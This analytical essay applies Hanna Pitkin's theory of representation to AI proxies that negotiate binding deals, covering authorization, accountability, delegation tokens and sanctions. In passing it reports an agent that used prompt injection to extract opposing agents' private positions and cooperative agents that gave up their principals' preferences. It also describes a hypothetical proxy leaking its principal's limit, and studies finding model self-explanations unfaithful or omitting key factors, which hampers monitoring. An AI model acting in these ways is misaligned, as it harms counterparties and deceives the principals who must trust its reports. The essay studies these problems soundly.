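# Pitkin's Formalistic and Substantive Views of Representation Applied to AI Proxies

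## Pitkin's theory of representation and how AI proxies bargain

Representation means acting or standing for someone who is absent. Political theorists have studied it mainly in parliaments, but lawyers, brokers and trustees also represent people, and some firms now let AI systems negotiate for them. An AI proxy is an AI system that negotiates for a person or firm, called the principal, and can commit the principal to terms. Suppose a proxy negotiates a binding contract, but the principal cannot follow the bargaining, meaning that the principal does not understand its moves and terms well enough to judge them and object to them. Did the proxy represent the principal?

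Whether an AI proxy represents someone depends on what representation means. Most discussions of that question start from *The Concept of Representation* (1967) by Hanna Pitkin (1931–2023), a political theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. Pitkin distinguishes several meanings of the word, and an AI proxy can satisfy one while failing another.

### Pitkin's method and definition

Pitkin collects the ordinary uses of "represent" and related words and asks what each use presupposes. A painting represents a saint, an actor represents a king, a barrister represents a client, and a member of parliament represents a district. Castiglione and Warren (2013), in *A New Ecology of Democratic Representation?*, stress that Pitkin surveyed art, theatre, religion and law to show how meanings that first developed there influenced the political one. A note in Pitkin's book describes its approach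 as "Austinian", after J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who treated the distinctions of everyday speech as evidence about concepts.

*Hanna Fenichel Pitkin and the Dilemmas of Political Thinking* (Mathiowetz, 2016) explains that Pitkin works from everyday usage because she distrusts stipulated definitions. Theorists who stipulate a meaning try to define away a tension that people still live with, so their readers' objections remain but go unspoken. Everyday usage gives readers something to check the theory against. A lawyer or software company therefore can't settle whether an AI proxy represents someone by defining "represented" as "bound by an agent with valid authority", because anyone who has felt unrepresented by a validly authorized agent would have grounds to object.

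Pitkin draws one basic definition from the many uses of the word "representation": to represent is to make present, in some sense, something that is not literally present. The definition is puzzling, since the same thing has to be both present and absent. It also has very little content. Pitkin cites the German jurist Hans Wolff's remark that one party making another present is "merely a formula", and that everything depends on how one understands it, when it is possible and what justifies it.

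Theorists have filled in the formula differently, which Pitkin explains by comparing representation to a complicated three-dimensional structure in the middle of a dark enclosure. Each theorist has taken a flash photograph of it from one angle. The photographs are accurate but partial, and it is a mistake to treat any one of them as the whole structure.

The photograph metaphor implies that the different views of representation show a single object, which Pitkin came to doubt. Castiglione and Warren point to a footnote in which, after reading Wittgenstein, Pitkin calls the metaphor "in some respects profoundly misleading" about concepts and language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* reports a related criticism, that Pitkin never explains how the different views fit together and treats the concept as unified in some places and paradoxical in others. This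 matters for a principal who cannot follow the bargaining. If the views share one underlying structure, the question of whether the proxy represented the principal should have one answer, however hard to find. But the question may have several answers if the word only has overlapping uses, in which case it helps to specify which use is meant.

### The four views

On the formalistic view, representation consists in formal arrangements that come before or after the action. Authorization, the version Pitkin traces to Thomas Hobbes, is a grant of the right to act for someone, which makes the act count as that person's own. Accountability means having to answer for an action afterwards, by explaining it or facing a sanction. Neither arrangement contains a standard for how well a representative behaves, so one can ask only whether the representative holds the position properly or can be held to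 account.

On the descriptive view, one thing represents another by resembling it, and the representation is judged by its accuracy. A map represents a coastline and a sample represents a population because they share its relevant features. On this view, a legislature represents a country by being like it in miniature.

On the symbolic view, a representative stands for people as a flag or a monarch stands for a nation. The representative doesn't need to look like them or do anything in particular for them, as long as they accept the representative as their symbol.

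On the substantive view, representing means acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them. A representative can do this well or badly, and people can disagree about which. They can also disagree about the standard for judging this, because some theorists equate a person's interest with the person's expressed preferences and others with what is objectively good for that person.

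Authors use "substantive" slightly differently. Castiglione and Warren apply it to everything that is not formalistic, which they divide into "standing for" (descriptive and symbolic) and "acting for". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it only for "acting for", which is more convenient when discussing a negotiator.

Pitkin thought that many disputes about representatives persist because the parties apply different views of representation without noticing. The same can happen with an AI proxy. One person may point to the signed mandate while another complains that the proxy gave away the wrong thing. Both can be right about the facts and still disagree about whether representation took place.

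### From politics to a private negotiation

Pitkin wrote about politics rather than supplier contracts, but the basic definition of representation doesn't mention the state, and much of the evidence for the four views comes from outside it. People also act for others in private life. Castiglione and Warren list the trustee, the deputed agent, the fiduciary and the expert as different forms of acting for another, and a private client might engage any of them. Later theorists have also applied the concept to unelected lobbyists, campaign groups and international bodies.

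In one respect a private principal is an easier case than a constituency. A district of half a million voters has no single will, and someone has to work out who "the people" are before anyone can act for them. A person selling a car has wishes that the person can simply state. (A firm falls somewhere in between, since the employee who briefs the proxy, the manager who sets the budget and the owners who bear the loss may want different things.)

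Pitkin's theory applies less well to AI proxies in the book's last chapter, which argues that political representation is a public, institutional arrangement. According to the abstract of *Political Representation*, the version of that chapter in the French journal *Raisons politiques*, representation is a feature of the system and not of an individual. It adds that the system must make responsiveness to the people a standing institution, primarily through free elections, and that the national interest emerges from the interaction of local representatives. A government can therefore be representative as a whole even if a single legislator neglects the voters for years.

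Pitkin's account of what it means to act for someone applies to AI proxies. She also explains how a whole system can be representative even when individual members are not, but this mostly does not apply to private negotiations, which usually have no such system around them. The other proxy works for the other side, no election follows, and no colleague makes up for an AI proxy that ignores its principal. Any responsiveness to the principal therefore has to come from the proxy itself or from the rules and software that surround it.

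### How an AI proxy bargains

Most AI proxies of 2026 run on large language models, which take in and generate text. For example, a café owner whose lease is about to expire might have a proxy negotiate the renewal, which involves five steps.

Bargaining through an AI proxy begins with a briefing. The café owner tells the agent her goals and limits, such as the highest acceptable rent, the length of the lease and a strong wish to keep the terrace. Some briefings are much simpler. 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news item based on reporting by the Financial Times, describes a September 2026 experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which employees gave their agents only a list of books in order of preference. Both kinds of briefing are incomplete. The café owner, for example, will not think to mention the loading bay until the landlord asks for it back.

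Next, the principal or a developer's software turns the briefing into instructions, the text that the model receives before the negotiation starts. The instructions set out the task, the limits, the tone and what the proxy may do without asking. They can include much that the principal never said. In the book experiment, some agents were told to be tough and merciless, and they did slightly better. Developers also add general rules, which a principal may never read. Anthropic has explored having the user sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow, according to a person close to the company.

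The two sides then exchange offers. At each turn, the model receives its instructions and the conversation so far, then generates the next message, which may be a proposal, question, refusal, or concession. Many systems first generate some private reasoning that the other side does not see. This repeats until one side accepts or walks away, and the whole negotiation can take place without the principal reading any of it. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic is still weighing how often an agent should stop and consult its user, among other questions.

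Agents fill the gaps in their briefings at this step. Some of the more cooperative agents in the book experiment accepted titles lower on their principals' lists so that every agent in the market could get a book. That may have been decent, and some of the employees might have approved, but employees who rank books have not asked for this. A layperson would struggle even to recognise some other moves. In a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, one successful agent used prompt injection to get opposing agents to disclose their private positions. Prompt injection means putting text in a message so that the opposing model treats it as an instruction.

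The fourth step is commitment. The proxy may have the power to accept terms alone, or it may need a person to confirm the deal. Firms often start by requiring confirmation and later let the proxy commit alone. 鲍's *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍* reports an interview with Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells purchasing agents. Keil's customers begin with negotiations of $10,000 or $20,000, in which the agent drafts a suggestion for every round and an employee approves it before it goes out. As trust grows, they let the agent settle purchases on its own, first for thousands of dollars and later for tens or hundreds of thousands. Lio keeps human engineers involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions.

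Finally, the proxy reports back to the café owner with the new lease and probably a summary of the talks. There may also be a full transcript, but reading it would take much of the time the proxy was meant to save. The proxy generates the summary, so an owner who relies on it has only the proxy's own account of how it bargained.

### Proxies in use

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate more supplier deals than any human team could handle, and the terms are binding, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Agents have also begun to make deals with other firms' agents. *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку* (Осипов, 2026) covers the announcement at a Russian conference in November 2026 of a cross-border deal between a Russian agent and an Indian one.

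The supplier deals show that a principal can lose track of the bargaining even when each negotiation is simple. An experienced buyer at Walmart could presumably understand any one of these exchanges, but nobody could read them all. Keil says that before agents, companies did not haggle over purchases below about $50,000 because they lacked the staff. Keil concludes that even an imperfect agent carries almost no risk, since the alternative was no negotiation. But Keil is selling the product, and the argument is sound only for price. An agent that wins a discount by accepting a longer contract or weaker delivery terms can leave its principal worse off than paying the first quote would have.

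Firms also limit the authority of agents that select and buy products without bargaining. In November 2026, for example, Amazon updated AWS Marketplace, its online store for business software, so that companies can give such agents a budget and set rules for which purchases need a person's approval. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, quotes Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon executive in charge, as saying that the buyer is responsible for setting these limits. Yanchyshyn gives the example of a product manager who asks an agent to build a website and may not know which sign-in service to choose. Such a manager could approve the purchase but would add little judgment by doing so.

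### Why the question matters

In all of these arrangements, the principal keeps the formal powers to appoint the proxy, cap its spending, demand a report and switch it off, but can still lose influence over what the proxy agrees to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and co-authors, 2025) describes a similar danger for whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and participation. The paper argues that as AI takes over that work, voting and consumer choice may become less effective without anyone seizing power. This is a forecast about large systems, not about contracts as such. But prices, wages, rents and terms of service are much of what an economy determines, and people who hand over the bargaining for all of them could end up with very little influence over the agreements they still sign.

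Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that no policy or legal framework yet exists for AI models that make deals on people's behalf. What such a framework should contain depends on which view of representation its drafters hold. If the formalistic view is complete, a clear mandate and a spending limit are enough, and the proxy owes nothing more to the café owner who cannot follow the talks. If representing also means acting in the owner's interest and being responsive to the owner, the mandate could be in order while nobody represented the owner. A court or a developer would then have to examine how the proxy bargained as well as who appointed it.

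## Representation as authorization

Chapter 16 of Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) is the classic statement of the view that a valid appointment settles who represents whom. In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—I*, Pitkin (1964) ranked the chapter's analysis among the most serious in the history of political philosophy. She also called it "temptingly plausible" and "peculiarly wrong".

### Author and actor

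Hobbes starts from the word "person", which comes from the Latin for a stage mask. He calls someone who speaks and acts for himself a natural person, and someone who does so for another an artificial person. A café owner is a natural person when she haggles with her landlord herself. If she sends a solicitor instead, the solicitor is an artificial person during the meeting.

Hobbes calls the café owner the author and the solicitor the actor if she "owns" what the solicitor says and does. He means ownership almost literally. A right to do an action is called authority, just as a right to possess a thing is called dominion. The café owner has the right to sign a lease and can license the solicitor to sign it for her. The signature then counts as hers and binds her as if she had signed the lease herself.

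The author can limit the grant of authority or give it "without stint". An author who limits it owns only the actions he commissioned. Hobbes's political argument depends on unlimited grants: subjects authorize everything their sovereign does, so they cannot accuse the sovereign of injuring them without accusing themselves. Hobbes also warns anyone who deals with an actor to check the actor's authority first. If the actor falsely claimed it, the contract binds only the actor.

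Pitkin stresses how lopsided this arrangement is. In *Hobbes's Concept of Representation—II*, Pitkin (1964) summarises Hobbes as holding that the representative freely exercises the right to act, while the represented is bound by the action and responsible for it. The solicitor can now do something she could not do before, and the café owner has to pay the rent. The solicitor may owe her client care under a contract or professional rules, but Hobbes's idea of representing does not require it. It also follows that every act within the grant represents the author equally well. If the café owner authorized any rent up to $5,000 a month, a lease at $5,000 represents her as much as one at $3,500.

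Scholars dispute whether Hobbes thought all representation worked like this. Orwin (1975), in *On the Sovereign Authorization*, argues that Hobbes presents authorization in *Leviathan* as one kind of representation, although it is the only kind he uses in his political doctrine. Some of Hobbes's examples support this. He says a hospital or a bridge can have a representative but cannot authorize one, so the authority has to come from its owner or governor. If Orwin is right, Pitkin's criticism applies more to Hobbes's politics than to his general account of representation. It still applies to anyone who thinks a signed mandate is enough to make an AI proxy a representative.

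### Pitkin's objection

Pitkin compares the grant of authority to a black box. The person granting authority sets the box's limits at the start, and the representative may do anything within them. People ordinarily say that a representative served them well or badly, or stopped representing them while still in the post. On the authorization view, such judgments make sense only if the representative exceeded those limits.

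Pitkin thinks Hobbes's argument is tempting because readers bring their own expectation that a representative will look after the people represented. Calling the sovereign a representative therefore suggests that the sovereign will do so, though Hobbes's definition doesn't require this. A company that advertises an AI proxy as "representing" its customers benefits from the same expectation, even if its terms of service only make the customers liable for what the proxy signs.

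A defender of the authorization view can reply that a counterparty needs to know only who is bound, which authorization determines. The landlord wants a tenant who must pay, and has no reason to care whether the tenant's proxy bargained skilfully. If bad bargaining could cancel the representation, either side could escape a contract it regretted by criticising its own agent, and few people would deal with agents.

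This seems right about the landlord. But the café owner already knows that the lease binds her, and that is her complaint. Pitkin objects that Hobbes's definition is incomplete, and the reply is compatible with that objection, because a rule can be adequate for enforcing contracts and still leave out most of what a principal wants from a representative.

The defender could also try to write the missing standards into the grant of authority. The café owner might authorize a lease only if it keeps the terrace and the proxy never mentions her budget. A proxy that trades away the terrace has then exceeded its authority, and Hobbes and Pitkin would agree that it did not represent her. This works for any complaint that the principal can foresee and write as a condition. It works much less well for an instruction like "get me the best rent you can", because a proxy that hardly tries has not violated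 any definite condition.

### Whether an AI can be the actor

Pitkin notes that the formalistic views assume a human representative. Even when Hobbes has someone represent a bridge, the actor is a man. But most of Hobbes's conditions concern the author, and these don't require the representative to be a person. The café owner has the right to sign a lease, she chooses the program and its limits, and its acceptance of the landlord's offer is hers because she authorized it.

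US law reaches a similar result without giving the program the legal status of an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed its terms.

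Hobbes's actor receives a right, which a program cannot hold. Treating the program as an instrument also avoids this problem, because the café owner exercises her own right through it, as a shopkeeper sells through a vending machine. But nobody would say the vending machine represents the shopkeeper. If an AI proxy is only an instrument, the contract binds the principal because she made it herself, and there may be no representative.

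The rule about invented authority does need a human actor, or at least one that can owe money. Hobbes makes the impostor answer for the contract, and courts do something similar. In a 1923 case at the High Court of Australia, Chief Justice Knox held that a person who assumes to act as an agent promises, expressly or by implication, to have the authority, and that a counterparty can sue for breach of that promise. An AI cannot make such a promise and has nothing to pay with. A landlord misled by an unauthorized program has to find a person behind it, such as its developer or whoever launched it. (A human actor can also face questions and penalties after a valid deal, which is a matter of accountability.)

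### How people authorize AI agents

Because an AI cannot pay damages for a false claim of authority, counterparties have more reason to check its authority before dealing with it. Most proposals for checking authority build on existing login standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one online service limited access to another, so that a calendar can read an airline itinerary, for example. OpenID Connect adds proof of who the user is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends both standards to AI agents.

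In their scheme, the user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token, a small data file that the agent can show to others. The token refers to two more files, one identifying the user and one the agent. It can also describe what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it. The user's digital signature makes forgery impractical. The landlord's software can therefore verify the agent's authority with the identity provider instead of trusting the agent.

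Defining the scope of the permission is harder. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and accounts, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a report. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably because it can list the resources. Task limits usually have to be written in natural language, where a phrase like "sensitive data" is ambiguous and a hostile message can manipulate the model that interprets the limits. They therefore recommend formal resource limits as the foundation. A language model can translate the user's plain instructions into formal rules, which the user then checks.

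Spending limits also work best when they are enforced outside the model. A user could paste a credit card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stick to a budget, but then the limit is only as reliable as the agent. South and colleagues prefer a booking service that stores the card securely and refuses any payment over the cap. This protects the café owner from a proxy that overspends, but no rule about accounts or payments can express an instruction like "be firm, but don't sour the relationship".

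In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) list six types of delegation. The broadest is full delegation, in which the agent "speaks for" the user without constraints, as in Hobbes's authority "without stint." The narrower types restrict the agent to certain actions, conditions or times, require several people to approve the delegation, or limit how many times agents can pass the authority on. Ibrahim and Li object that an ordinary token's contents stay fixed while the agent's situation changes. Their system instead keeps a live record of delegations and checks it at every request. An agent can open a document only if it is working in the right context and a chain of delegations leads back to a human who may open that document. Hobbes likewise thought that authority must come from someone who has the right to act.

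*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), distinguishes a grant, which delegates part of the user's authority, from an approval, which confirms a particular sensitive operation. Approvals give the user more control in principle, but South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start accepting them without reading them. On the authorization view, an approval given this way is as valid as a carefully considered one.

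Revocation can also fail in practice. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may have passed work to another agent that carries on after the plan changes, or queued a message that goes out after the user has withdrawn approval. They also note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. Bargaining depends on this distinction because the café owner's proxy needs to know the highest rent she would accept but must not tell the landlord.

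### Authority to trade up to $50,000

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, give an example that is simple enough to state exactly. Alice owns an agent called AgentX and allows it to trade up to $50,000 between two times, t₁ and t₂. She signs a credential that names her as the issuer and AgentX as the subject, so no other agent can use it. For a user u, an agent a, a permission p and a time t, the paper's test amounts to this:

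Authorized(u, a, p, t) ⇔ (u, a) ∈ Own ∧ ∃ t₁, t₂ [(u, a, p, t₁, t₂) ∈ Del ∧ t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂] ∧ ¬Revoked(u, a, p, t)

The user must own the agent and have delegated this permission to it. The delegation must be within its dates, and the user must not have revoked it. A digital wallet on a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly) checks these conditions before it carries out a trade. Ramil and colleagues prove that the wallet acts for the user if and only if the user has authorized the action in this sense, provided that fewer than a third of those computers are faulty.

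The proof still leaves Alice exposed in some ways. The time t is when the network finalises a trade, so if Alice revokes the permission while a trade is pending, the trade may go through first. The paper suggests a compulsory waiting period for large trades, so that a revocation sent before the period begins takes effect in time. The test also doesn't count money already spent, so five trades of $40,000 could each pass unless the permission itself tracks a budget, as it does in some of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey.

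Suppose AgentX uses this authority to buy Alice a delivery van. The seller's agent would have accepted $41,000, but AgentX lets slip in its second message that it can spend $50,000, and they settle on $48,000, which AgentX pays from the wallet.

| Question about the purchase | Does the credential settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did Alice give AgentX the right to trade? | Yes |
| Was the permission still in force? | Yes, together with the revocation record |
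| Was the price within her limit? | Yes |
| Would the seller have taken less? | No |
| Did AgentX give away her limit? | No |
| Did the van suit her business? | No |

Zhou and Zhang caution that completing a task does not show that an agent stayed within its authority. The van example shows that an agent can also stay within its authority and do the job badly, as AgentX did. On the authorization view, AgentX still represented Alice as fully as it would have at $41,000.

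Ramil and colleagues also monitor how agents behave, but to detect whether someone has secretly replaced the model. Their system compares figures such as response time and refusal rate with the agent's registered specification. In one example, an agent that should respond within 200 milliseconds takes 220, which raises a warning. The system would not raise a warning about an agent that negotiates poorly but performs consistently.

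Alice could narrow AgentX's authority by forbidding it to reveal her limit, and software could block that figure from outgoing messages. But a seller might still infer it from how quickly AgentX raises its offers. To prevent that, Alice would have to specify how AgentX should bargain, which is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

### Representation without authorization

Some theorists deny that authorization is what makes someone a representative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld's 2006 general theory of representation holds that someone is a representative if a relevant audience accepts them as one. The theory is meant to cover undemocratic cases too. A dictator's ambassador to the United Nations can vote on a country's behalf because the other members accept the ambassador, even if the country's people had no say. Whether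 the ambassador ought to have that position is a separate question.

Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, makes a similar claim about informal representatives, who speak for others without being formally elected or selected. They acquire the role when and because an audience treats them as speaking or acting for someone else. A woman might go to a council meeting to complain about traffic on her own behalf, and become her street's representative because the councillors treat her complaint as the whole street's. Her neighbours have not authorized her, and she may not know that she represents them.

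In Salkin's view, authorization still affects what a representative can do. All informal representatives have the power to influence what their audience believes about the group they represent. Those the group has authorized can also gain the power to negotiate and make commitments for it.

Suppose that an AI agent writes to the landlord on the café owner's behalf. The owner's delegation expired last week, but the landlord doesn't check and starts to bargain. If the landlord is the relevant audience, the agent represents the owner on Rehfeld's account. Salkin writes about people and groups, mostly in politics, but describes informal political representation as one kind of a more general phenomenon. If that phenomenon includes representation by software, the agent is the owner's informal representative. Both accounts are easier to extend to AI than Hobbes's, since they depend on how the audience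 behaves, and a landlord can treat a program as speaking for someone as readily as they can treat a solicitor that way.

Salkin's concept of the power to influence also explains how an agent can harm a principal without binding her. If the agent mentions that the café owner would pay almost anything to keep the terrace, her bargaining position is weaker from then on, even if the agent never had authority to sign and no contract results.

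The law gives an audience's belief less weight. The textbook chapter *Liability of Principal and Agent; Termination of Agency* describes a stranger who walks into a lumberyard, claims to be a contractor's agent and charges a load of wood to the contractor's account. The contractor owes nothing, even if the seller sincerely believed the stranger. The doctrine of apparent authority protects a counterparty who reasonably believes that an agent has authority, but only if that belief comes from something the principal said or did.

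A Pitkinian could reply to Rehfeld that ordinary speech distinguishes representing someone from passing for their representative. If the café owner found the messages, she might tell the landlord, "That thing doesn't speak for me." The landlord would take this as correcting a mistake, but on Rehfeld's account he had made none, because the agent did represent her until he stopped accepting it. Rehfeld could answer that she is really denying the agent's legitimacy. But then the audience has taken over the role of Hobbes's author, and Pitkin's objection still applies, because an agent that bargains well for the café owner and one that gives everything away would represent her equally if the landlord accepted them.

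The objection is weaker against Salkin, who holds that informal representatives owe due care to the people they speak for, and that audiences have duties when they put someone in that role. If the audience's duties extend to private bargaining, the landlord may have wronged the café owner by not checking whether the agent's delegation was still valid before using what the agent revealed about her.

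## Representation as accountability

AgentX overpaid for Alice's van, but on the authorization view it still represented her. On Pitkin's other formalistic view, the accountability view, a representative is someone who will have to answer to those she represents for what she does. On this view, a politician represents her district because its voters can remove her at the next election, rather than because they elected her, as the authorization view holds.

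Pitkin gave this view much less space than Hobbes's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she called it "not an important strand in the literature of representation" and examined the possible meanings of accountability less closely than the other views. The accountability view deserves more attention for AI proxies, because a principal who cannot write down in advance how a proxy should bargain might still hope to correct the proxy afterwards.

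### Why accountability is also formalistic

Pitkin treats the accountability view as a reaction to the authorization view. Hobbes places the obligations on the people represented, whereas accountability theorists require the representative to answer to them. These theorists expect a representative who must face the voters later to look after them in the meantime.

Pitkin objects that their definition leaves out this expectation and requires only that a representative be held to account at the end. A politician who neglects her district for four years and then loses her seat has been held to account, so by this definition she represented the district as fully as a colleague who worked hard and won. Pitkin therefore calls this view formalistic too, and complains that such theorists allow "no limits on, or standards for, the conduct of a representative".

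Alice, for example, might read the transcript, find that AgentX revealed her limit, and stop using it. On the accountability view, AgentX represented her even when it revealed the limit, because she had the power to stop using it later. Her reason for stopping is that she thinks a representative should not reveal such things, but the definition does not include that rule.

One could add the missing rule to the definition. Fearon (1999), in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, counts A as accountable to B only if there is an understanding that A must act in some way on B's behalf, and B can reward or sanction A for how well A does so. The first condition sets a standard, but that standard comes from the idea of acting for someone, which belongs to the substantive view. The second condition, taken alone, is still open to Pitkin's objection.

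Accountability does have one advantage over authorization. Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, points out that when an agent answers to a principal, the principal decides the basis for judging the agent's work and need not stick to her original instructions. The café owner can therefore blame a proxy for giving up the loading bay, although she never mentioned it in her briefing.

### Sanctions and explanations

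Jane Mansbridge, a political theorist at Harvard, treats giving an account and facing a sanction as two separate senses of accountability. Fearon thinks that talk of accountability without sanctions confuses accountability with moral responsibility. Waldron disagrees, and gives the example of a realtor who buys a house for a client. The client may trust him completely and have no thought of firing him, but he still owes her an account because he is doing her business in her name. He cannot tell her to find out for herself what he did. He must also explain it in a way she can understand, if at all possible, as a lawyer must explain a plea bargain. If Waldron is right, when a principal cannot follow the bargaining, her agent has a duty to help her understand it.

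Mansbridge also distinguishes two models of the relationship between principals and agents. In the sanctions model, the two want different things, so the principal watches the agent closely, rewards good behaviour and punishes bad. In the selection model, the principal looks for an agent who already wants to do what she wants done. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, says this works when the agent has such motives independently of the principal, and the principal has good information about them or about past conduct that reveals them. She compares selection to choosing a horse that wants to run instead of relying on the whip.

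An agent chosen this way still owes explanations. Mansbridge calls a one-way explanation narrative accountability. In deliberative accountability, both sides ask and answer questions, partly to find out whether they still want the same things. A solicitor who writes to the café owner to explain why he gave up the loading bay provides narrative accountability. If they meet, and she asks where the delivery vans will stop while he asks how much a lower rent is worth to her, the accountability becomes deliberative. Mansbridge accepts that real relationships mix the selection and sanctions models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her description of the selection model as having "selection at its core and sanctions at its periphery".

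### Who would bear the sanction

The simplest sanction is dismissal, which Andeweg and Thomassen (2005), in *Modes of Political Representation*, describe as the ultimate sanction a principal can apply after the event. A solicitor dismissed by the café owner would lose fees and perhaps other clients, and fear of that might have made him work harder beforehand. When she cancels an AI proxy, the underlying model stays the same and continues negotiating for its other users.

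Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, nevertheless argue that AI agents respond to incentives. An agent pursuing a goal changes course when one route becomes harder, whether because of slow hardware or a fine. A penalty can influence an agent that isn't conscious, as long as the penalty hinders the agent's goal and the agent learns of it while working. They have built an online simulation in which language models adapt their behaviour as legal incentives shift.

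This is good evidence that a stated penalty can influence a model, but the statement might work just as another instruction. Suppose the software includes a warning to the café owner's proxy that she will dismiss it if it reveals her limit. The proxy might guard the limit just as well if she had no power to dismiss it. A human agent eventually learns which threats are empty, but a proxy that starts each negotiation with no memory of earlier ones never does, so her actual power to dismiss it adds nothing.

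Developers can also retrain a model that bargained badly. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that holding an agent responsible requires an act, such as a penalty, meant to shape its future behaviour, and that "improving" a model meets this requirement only trivially. Replacing a car's worn brakes changes how the car will behave without penalising it. Unlike a repair, a penalty can work because the agent expects it and acts differently to avoid it. Dai adds that a model might cause harm even when it is as good as its developer can make it, which would leave nothing to repair.

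Dai also doubts that language models meet the conditions for responsibility that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit propose. The agent must face a choice that could be right or wrong, be able to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. Dai mainly doubts that language models have this control, since a model that generates "action A is better than action B" has not thereby done A. This doubt is weaker for an AI proxy, because generating an acceptance can commit the principal to a new lease. A proxy might therefore come closer to meeting the conditions than the chatbots Dai discusses, but still have nothing that a penalty could take away.

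Customers can leave the developer, which the political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane call market accountability, and courts could award damages against it. But on the accountability view, whoever answers to the represented is the representative. If only the developer can answer, then the café owner's representative is a company that knows nothing about her lease. A law firm answers for its junior solicitors in much the same way, but it can ask the junior what happened, whereas a developer with millions of users will mostly respond to complaints in bulk.

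The café owner is the person most certain to suffer from a bad negotiation. She pays the rent for the full lease, and if she dismisses the proxy, she also has to find another.

### Finding the proxy that bargained

*Democracy Administered*, a book on public administration, names three core values of electoral accountability: identifiability, evaluability and the probability of sanction. A sanction has to reach the right party, and AI proxies make that party harder to identify. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Signed delegation tokens can provide thin identity, but sanctioning the AI itself requires thick identity, which is much harder to establish. For example, a lease proxy might have used temporary copies of itself that no longer exist,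 along with a cheaper model from another company, and the developer may have updated everything by the time the café owner complains.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the problem with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin behaves badly. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If instead each twin is happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's wrongs, and the law has to punish both. Copies of a model raise the same problem, because shutting one down is a penalty only if the goals belong to that copy and not to all the copies together.

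The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Its acts would count only if they carried its digital certificate. AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal, so those managing an A-corp would avoid wrongs that made it liable for damages, and they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. The café owner could then sue the A-corp that negotiated her lease.

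This would give a proxy something to lose, but only by giving it interests of its own. An A-corp trying to build up its funds has a reason to use less computing power on the café owner's lease whenever she is unlikely to notice. The sanctions model is meant to address such conflicts of interest, but a proxy with no funds or long-term plans might not have had this conflict in the first place.

### Whether a proxy's explanation is true

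A proxy doesn't need to own anything to give an account. It can also explain a lease in plain language and answer questions for as long as the café owner wants to ask them, which few solicitors would do. But its explanation may not match what drove its behaviour. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) draws the usual distinction between a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and a plausible one, which merely sounds reasonable.

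*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a practical test. A model might read that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and judge the act generous. Researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the judgment changes, a faithful explanation of the new judgment mentions the secrecy. If it doesn't change, a faithful explanation leaves the secrecy out. Let Y and Y′ be the decisions before and after the researchers add a factor Δ, and let Z′ be the explanation of Y′. The explanation is faithful when

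Y ≠ Y′ ⇔ Z′ mentions Δ

Someone could test a lease proxy by running the same negotiation with and without a remark from the landlord that another tenant is waiting. If the remark makes the proxy concede $300 a month, but its report mentions only market rents, the report is unfaithful.

Models' explanations carry some information about their decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a model's decisions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on which model was explaining itself, and corrected 11.0% to 36.5% of the predictions that were wrong without them.

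Studies disagree about whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit an input to change their own answer, and measured how often this worked. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that weak models explained themselves poorly, but that size no longer made a consistent difference past a modest level of ability.

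Other experiments add a hint to the question. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a multiple-choice question follows a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, which the researchers pick at random from those the model had not chosen. They then study the cases in which the model switches to that option. The paper argues that the model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the professor. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but an omission can still mislead the café owner as badly as a falsehood. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier research showing that models can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors. It also cites evidence that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output, which is usually all a principal sees.

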